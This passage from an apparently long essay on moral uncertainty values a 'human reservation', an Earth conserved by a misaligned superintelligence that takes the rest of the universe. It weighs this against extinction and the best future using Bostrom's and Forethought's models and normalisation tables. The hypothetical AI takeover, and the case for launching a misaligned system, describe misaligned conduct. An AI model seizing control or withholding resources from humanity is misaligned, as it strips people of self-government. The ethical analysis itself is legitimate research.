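Suppose the future holds a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction, and a project turns half of the extinction risk into a chance of the reservation. If the reservation counts as a catastrophe, neither P nor K changes and the project scores zero. But on the bounded theory, which values the reservation at 0.8, the project is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, as much as adding 16 percentage points to the chance of the best future. If the reservation does not count as a catastrophe, P rises from 0.6 to 0.8, K falls from 1 to 0.95, and the formula also gives 0.16. So a person has to decide what the reservation is worth before using the formula, and the panda example already assumes an answer.

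This also matters for Forethought's advice to work on any problem where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Given the 60% chance above, a project to make the AI merciful could pass that test on the bounded theory by moving less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability from extinction to the reservation. No such project could pass on the linear theory.

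Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling could conclude that humans conserved on Earth are worth almost nothing by averaging the views with their scales matched at Earth, but Forethought is wary of methods like that. Its paper considers someone who thinks the best use of resources may be ten times as good as ordinary uses, or a thousand times, or a hundred thousand times. She knows too little to be a hundred times more confident in the thousandfold view than in the next one. If she matches the views on some small difference, such as whether she stubs her toe today, the more extreme view dominates her average at every step, and the expected value of the best use grows without limit. Forethought concludes that such comparisons probably give too much weight to views with an extreme upside. That would remove one of the main arguments from ordinary moral uncertainty for valuing conserved humans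 at almost nothing.

### Comfort and a sliver of matter

Some people in online discussions of AI risk think humanity will probably end up comfortable but permanently powerless, and they consider this a great loss even though they do not expect the AI to be cruel. A superintelligent AI could provide excellent medicine, housing and education using a trivial share of its matter and energy, the only things it would have to economise on. The one harm it would leave in place is the limit on humanity's resources, because lifting that limit would mean giving up something it wanted.

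People in the reservation would bear part of this loss, along with people who never get to exist. Bostrom's 2013 point about digital minds applies to those in the reservation, since a fixed stock of matter would eventually limit how long someone whose mind runs on a computer could live and how far her abilities could grow. A civilisation with one star's worth of fuel would also run out of energy long before one with a galaxy's worth.

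The argument is much weaker for someone who expects people to remain mortal. Her grandchildren would live about eighty years with or without access to other galaxies, and most people's lives would go on much as before. Some writers describe the same arrangement as a good outcome, perhaps because they picture ordinary lifespans while its critics picture people who live as long as the resources last.

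Some participants would not call it a tragedy if AIs took nine tenths of the available space and humans flourished in the rest, even though ten times as many happy people could have existed. One reason they give is that creating new happy people matters less than guaranteeing good lives for existing ones. That reason also supports accepting a human reservation on Earth. But someone who is content with a tenth of the space because it seems generous need not be content with a share of 10⁻²².

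### Counting the years of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the most developed case for giving weight only to existing people. He is partly replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculation, although his earlier work on existential risk gave them almost all the weight.

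His simplest model counts years of life. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable on this measure. Bostrom also includes models in which extra years are worth less and less, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

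He adds that the acceptable probability of a *misaligned* superintelligence is higher still, and plausibly 100%, because it is far from certain that everyone would die. He cites Katja Grace (2022), Paul Christiano (2023) and Greenblatt on that point. But his conclusion depends on what the survivors receive. Suppose misalignment is certain, the AI kills everyone with probability d, and the survivors have L years left on average. Launching is better than never launching if

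(1 − d) × L > 40.

If the AI gives the survivors 1,400 years, this holds for any d below 97%. If it gives them 40 years, this holds for no value of d, and even a small chance of extinction makes a certain takeover worse than never building the system.

The same numbers give a share of value for the reservation. Bostrom does not calculate one, but on his measure a sure reservation is as good as a chance p of an aligned superintelligence, with immediate death otherwise, when p is the survivors' years divided by 1,400. If extra years are worth less and less, say because the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, the share is the square root of that figure:

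| What the AI provides | Years left | Share, every year equal | Share, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's life expectancy | 40 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Twenty extra years | 60 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Rejuvenation, with life half as good as under an aligned AI | 1,400 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Rejuvenation, with life equally good | 1,400 | 1 | 1 |

So the reservation may lose most of the value even if we ignore future generations. The presentist's share was about 0.91 in the earlier calculation because the best future improved people's remaining years without adding to them. If an aligned AI could greatly extend life, an AI that kept everyone comfortable but withheld life-extending medicine would leave present people with about 3% of what they could have had.

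### Objections to leaving out future people

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, where many of the comments are about whether anyone should value the future this way. One critic compares the approach to asking what a person should do if she wants to live and is indifferent to killing others. He argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's existence on a faint hope of immortality.

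To show how far it departs from common opinion, he imagines that everyone on Earth becomes infertile but lives happily until death. He is confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, but nothing is lost on Bostrom's measure. By the same reasoning, a reservation where no child is ever born is as good as one that lasts a billion years, provided the people alive at the start live equally well. Anyone who values the reservation because humanity continues there must be relying on another theory, such as the bounded one.

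Defenders reply that people's behaviour is closer to Bostrom's measure than to a concern for all possible future people. Birth rates are falling around the world, and politics is mostly about the living. One commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is evidence of what people care about, but it doesn't settle whether they are right. Another commenter argues that while there is suffering in the world, it isn't obvious that creating new happy people is the altruistic thing to do.

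Jan Kulveit objects instead that a count of healthy years leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Including these wishes would make a lasting reservation better than a childless one, even if people who don't yet exist were given no weight of their own. It could also lower the reservation's share, because many people might want humanity to govern itself or to reach the stars.

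Bostrom answers that he doesn't claim the measure is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He suggests it might be one part of a more complex view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". Suppose such a parliament has 40 linear delegates, 35 bounded delegates and 25 from Bostrom's caucus, who count only the years of existing people. Under majority voting, the parliament gives the reservation the median delegate's share. The median delegate belongs to Bostrom's caucus if that caucus gives the reservation a share below 0.8. If the AI leaves people with 40 years each, the parliament's share is 0.03. If it gives them 1,400 good years, the median delegate is a bounded one and the share is 0.8, although no delegate has changed her ethical views.

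## 2025 and 2026: the methods compared on one set of futures

The reservation's value depends on who holds the seats in a moral parliament, but on the choice of units in an average. *No Easy Eutopia*, the 2025 essay that supplied the running example's 0.8, applies several choices of units to the same futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views. On the *linear view*, neither goodness nor badness has a limit; on the *ceiling-only view*, only goodness does; and on the *ceiling-and-floor view*, both do. The two views with a ceiling agree exactly about every future better than extinction.

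| Outcome | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The 0.0001 stands in for any small positive number, and the −10,000 for any enormous loss. If the person averages the columns as they are, common-sense utopia is worth

(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.0001) × ⅓ ≈ 0.533.

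Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a gamble with a 54% chance of the best future and a 46% chance of extinction. The exact figure is 53.3%, so the gamble is slightly better at 54%.

They present this as the obvious method but reject it, because nothing in the three views supports giving the best future the same value on all of them.

### When astronomers find more galaxies

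Moorhouse and MacAskill object to this extinction-to-best normalisation with an example from the history of astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. A person who fixes the best future at 1 on every view would then have cut the linear view's weight in any decision of known size to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that a view on which size matters should lose its influence because the universe is big.

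The running example shows how this could reverse a decision. Suppose someone evenly split between the linear and bounded theories believes that the Milky Way is all there is. She compares a guaranteed reservation with a gamble that has a 70% chance of settling the whole galaxy and a 30% chance of extinction. A settled galaxy is the best future she knows of, so the gamble scores 0.7 on both theories, while the reservation averages 0.4. Then she learns of 20 billion other galaxies. Settling the Milky Way is now worth only one 20-billionth on the linear theory, so the gamble's average drops to 0.35 and she prefers the reservation, even though neither option has changed.

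The same objection applies to normalising by the gap between the worst and best futures, or between the worst future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find variance normalisation more plausible, but if the person recalculates the variance whenever she learns what is physically possible, her verdict in the Milky Way case reverses in the same way. With weights of 0.3 for extinction, 0.69 for the reservation and 0.01 for the best future, the gamble scores about 4.5 against the reservation's 1.1 before the discovery, and 0.95 against 1.1 after it. She avoids this reversal only if she calculates the variance once, from a fixed prior that already covers universes of every size. Moorhouse and MacAskill do specify a fixed prior.

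Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that that condition creates a difficulty. Before anyone knew what the universe was like, on the linear view influence would have mattered most in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in this one, perhaps an infinite amount. If a scale fixed in that state of ignorance gives the linear view its influence in those worlds, little is left for it in the actual world.

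Suppose a person's prior gives a 1% chance that the reachable universe is a million times larger than it turned out to be, and the best future has a weight of 1% whatever the size. The linear theory's standard deviation is then about 10,000 times the value of the best future in our universe. After variance normalisation, the step from extinction to that future is worth about 0.0001 on the linear theory and 2.7 on the bounded one. At even credences, the reservation's share is 0.8, the same as if the person were certain of the bounded theory, compared with 0.17 when the prior includes only the actual universe.

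### Linking the views in pairs

The alternative that Moorhouse and MacAskill propose works by finding, for each pair of views, a range of cases on which the two agree.

On both the linear view and the ceiling-only view, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, and the two views agree about every trade-off that involves only bad things. To support the idea that the views also agree about *how* bad suffering is, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine gradually lowering the ceiling. As it nears zero, the ceiling-only view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. They think it plausible that suffering is equally bad on ordinary and negative utilitarianism. The worst future should therefore have the same value on the linear and ceiling-only views, which means multiplying every number in the linear column by 10,000.

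The two views with a ceiling agree about all futures better than extinction, and any reason for setting the ceiling at a particular level applies equally to both. The best future should therefore have the same value on both, so their columns need no adjustment. By this chain of comparisons, the best future is worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the other two.

Common-sense utopia is now worth 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the others. Although this method compares the views through suffering, it gives almost the same result as Greaves and Ord's content-based comparison, with the views roughly agreeing about a small, happy world. The results are close because, if one common-sense utopia nearly reaches the ceiling, a universe full of suffering exceeds the ceiling by about the same factor as a universe full of happiness exceeds common-sense utopia.

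The link through negative utilitarianism is the weakest part. Someone who stops caring about happiness might conclude that suffering matters as much as before, or that it matters more because it is now the only thing that matters. If she thinks suffering is ten times as important on the ceiling-only view, the best future is worth 1,000 on the linear view instead of 10,000.

### A safe option and an ambitious one

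Moorhouse and MacAskill test the methods on a choice between two options. They define eutopia as a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one.

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They report that extinction-to-best normalisation strongly favours the safety-focused option and rates the upside-focused one as far worse than extinction. Variance normalisation rates the two about equally, with safety slightly ahead. The pairwise method rates the upside-focused option far higher than the safety-focused one.

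One can check these rankings from the table of values by counting eutopia as the best future and dystopia as the worst. Variance also needs weights for the outcomes, and the figures here use 1% for the best future, 0.04% for the worst, 30% for extinction and the rest for common-sense utopia. Those weights are illustrative, chosen because they reproduce the published near-tie. Scores are comparable only within a row:

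| Method | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-to-best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst-to-best (range) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Worst-to-extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Variance | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the 10% chance of dystopia. On the ceiling-only view, that chance lowers expected value by 1,000 units, while no future can add more than 1. Even extinction-to-best normalisation would favour the upside-focused option if dystopia were less than about three times as bad as the best future is good, or if the chance of dystopia were below about one in 20,000 and the rest of that 10% went to extinction. Without dystopia, all five methods favour the upside-focused option.

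So the likelihood of such a future matters. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, doubts that the far future could contain huge numbers of lives not worth living, because beings who can end their lives would do so. The reader makes an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately to threaten altruists. The argument also fails for any being whose owner controls whether it keeps running. With a threshold of one in 20,000, the argument would need to be almost certainly right to change the extinction-to-best verdict.

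Variance normalisation is sensitive to how rare the worst future is compared with the best one. With weights of 1% for the best future and 0.04% for the worst, the options are almost level. If the worst future is as common as the best, at 1%, the upside-focused option wins by 1.58 to 0.76. If the worst future's weight falls fourfold from 0.04% to 0.01%, the upside-focused option scores −0.79 and is worse than extinction. Nobody knows how to measure the prior that sets these weights.

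The pairwise ranking depends much less on the chance of dystopia. The upside-focused option still ranks higher even if its entire 30% chance of failure is a chance of dystopia. The ranking reverses only if the person finds the ceiling-only view more than about five and a half times as credible as the linear view, or if the chance of eutopia falls below 25%. The test's 70% chance of eutopia is generous, since the essay argues that near-best futures are a narrow target.

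### How much larger the linear view looms

Moorhouse and MacAskill call comparisons between theories "very thorny" and their own treatment cursory. They conclude that reasonable methods give different answers about which options are best. Some are sensitive to extremes of both good and bad, and others mostly to extremes of bad. They also conclude that on the most plausible methods, variance and pairwise, the difference between extinction and the best future is greater on the linear view than on either view with a ceiling. Unbounded views should therefore count for more in choices among options that are all better than extinction, and on the fairest ways of averaging, anything short of a near-best future would still be a great loss.

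The choice that defines the reservation's share of value involves no outcome worse than extinction, so this conclusion applies to it directly. With equal credence in the three views, the methods give these shares:

| Method | Common-sense utopia | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-to-best | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Worst-to-best, or worst-to-extinction | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Variance, weights as above | 0.17 | 0.17 |
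| Pairwise | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻²² |

The reservation column uses 10⁻²² instead of 0.0001 and sets the worst future on the ceiling-only view at −10²², the value of a reachable universe devoted to suffering. These changes visibly affect only the pairwise method, where the reservation falls by eighteen orders of magnitude relative to common-sense utopia.

"Looms larger" therefore covers both a share of 0.17 and a share of practically nothing. Taken alone, it only sets an upper limit on the share. If the best future is worth at least as much on the linear theory as on the bounded one, the share in the two-theory example cannot exceed 0.4 at even credences or 0.792 at 1% credence in the linear theory. A person with that 1% credence, who is almost sure that value has a ceiling, can accept the conclusion and still think the reservation keeps most of what matters. Her share is 0.73 if the best future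 is worth ten times as much on the linear theory, and 0.40 if it is worth a hundred times as much. The pairwise method puts the multiple at about 10²².

The two-option test gives little guidance on choosing between these factors. The methods disagree in that test because of dystopia, which the reservation and the urn leave out. The test would be more relevant to someone deciding whether to let a merciful AI take over, since the alternative might carry a real risk of something worse than extinction. If the safety-focused option led to a reservation with 90% probability instead of common-sense utopia, every ranking in the test would stay the same.

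### Ever more extreme theories

The January 2026 paper *Beyond Existential Risk* repeats the comparison with a slightly different list of methods. Forethought replaces the pairwise method with one it calls *standard value*, which matches theories on a fixed small difference such as a stubbed toe. The best future is no better with a low ceiling on value than with no ceiling on any of the five methods. It is equally good on the range and extinction-to-best methods. On the other three, it is worse with a low ceiling if badness has no floor, or a floor further from zero than the ceiling. This agrees with *No Easy Eutopia*, which shares an author with the paper.

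But the paper then applies the same methods to theories that differ about the best use of resources. It examines whether the most efficient use, meaning the one that creates the most value per unit of resources, could be a thousand times better than almost anything a future civilisation is likely to do. Some reports of human experience suggest it could. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

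There is also evidence against it. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that extremes of feeling may be less extreme than their causes. Forethought also asks readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most readers will probably prefer the guarantee, which implies that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people did not evolve to be happy, so other kinds of mind might have far better experiences, and Forethought remains agnostic.

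Someone who matches theories about the best use on a stubbed toe runs into the regress that makes Forethought wary of such matching. She can avoid it only if her credence falls faster than the multiples rise. Suppose instead that each theory gets a tenth of the credence of the one before:

| Best use compared with ordinary uses | Credence | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.9 | 9 |
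| 1,000 times | 0.09 | 90 |
| 100,000 times | 0.009 | 900 |
| 10 billion times | 0.0009 | 9 million |

Each row outweighs all the rows above it, and the list could continue indefinitely. Although physics limits how much computation a star can power, a theory may rate a blissful computation as better than an ordinary life by any amount.

The average therefore has no finite value, as in the *St Petersburg game*. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible outcome adds £1 to the expected payoff (½ × £2, ¼ × £4, and so on), so the total is infinite. Few people would pay much to play, since half the time they would win only £2.

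If eutopia were infinitely valuable, averaging could not rank the options in the two-option test, because a 5% chance and a 70% chance of eutopia would both have infinite expected value. The reservation's share of value would be zero, because any chance of eutopia would be better than certain confinement.

The regress is a strong objection to standard value, and to the pairwise method too if it matches these theories on a fixed amount of suffering. Forethought also raises it against variance, but there the regress works only if the more extreme theories also make the best outcome rarer. Suppose the weights stay at 0.3 for extinction, 0.69 for ordinary uses of the universe and 0.01 for the best use. After rescaling, the step from extinction to the best use is worth 9.7 on a theory that values the best use at ten times an ordinary one, 10.06 at a thousand times and 10.05 at a hundred thousand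 times. The step stops growing because a larger gap also increases the standard deviation by which it is divided.

The regress does not justify ignoring the linear theory, on which the best future is worth a finite 10²² reservations. If a person kept the linear theory and excluded all more extreme theories, the reservation would still be nearly worthless on the pairwise method. But she would need a reason to stop there, because the rule "ignore theories with too much at stake" could also exclude the linear theory.

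### Readers' objections and the authors' replies

Some criticism of the 2026 paper is about the claim it argues against more than its arithmetic. Forethought argues against *Dichotomy*, the idea that almost all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, whatever people do. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Against Maxipok*, thinks this version is too strong to be worth refuting. He finds it more intuitive that most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best outcomes leave less than 10% of the available value, and so count as existential catastrophes themselves.

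A reservation is a permanent arrangement of this kind, and whether it fits his claim depends on the method. With equal credence in the three views, it keeps well over 10% on every method in the comparison except the pairwise one. Under variance normalisation, it would fall below 10% if the best future were a hundred times rarer. His claim is about most such arrangements, so a single exception would not refute it.

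Another reader, writing in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, accepts that near-best futures are a narrow target but questions whether to aim at one. By the essays' own account, humanity will probably miss, so the reader would rather make society better at moving towards good futures, even if it never reaches the best one. This objection to the upside-focused option's odds has force against any method that lets the linear view dominate, because such a method favours even a small chance of hitting the target. It gives less support to the reservation, where humanity can no longer move towards better futures.

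Replying to readers in the same thread, Fin Moorhouse warns against reading too much into small fractions. A future worth 10⁻⁵ of the best one could still be far better than the world today, and its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. Likewise, the reservation's 10⁻²² doesn't mean that people's lives there go badly.

Moorhouse also describes a person who is satisfied if her own "neck of the woods" is how she wants it and the rest of the future contains nothing she finds repugnant. He thinks such views may be less tenable than they look but are "not totally doomed". He has in mind someone who lives alongside other civilisations with different values, perhaps protected by trade. On a reservation, she could have the neighbourhood she wanted, but the AI would decide whether she kept it and what happened everywhere else.
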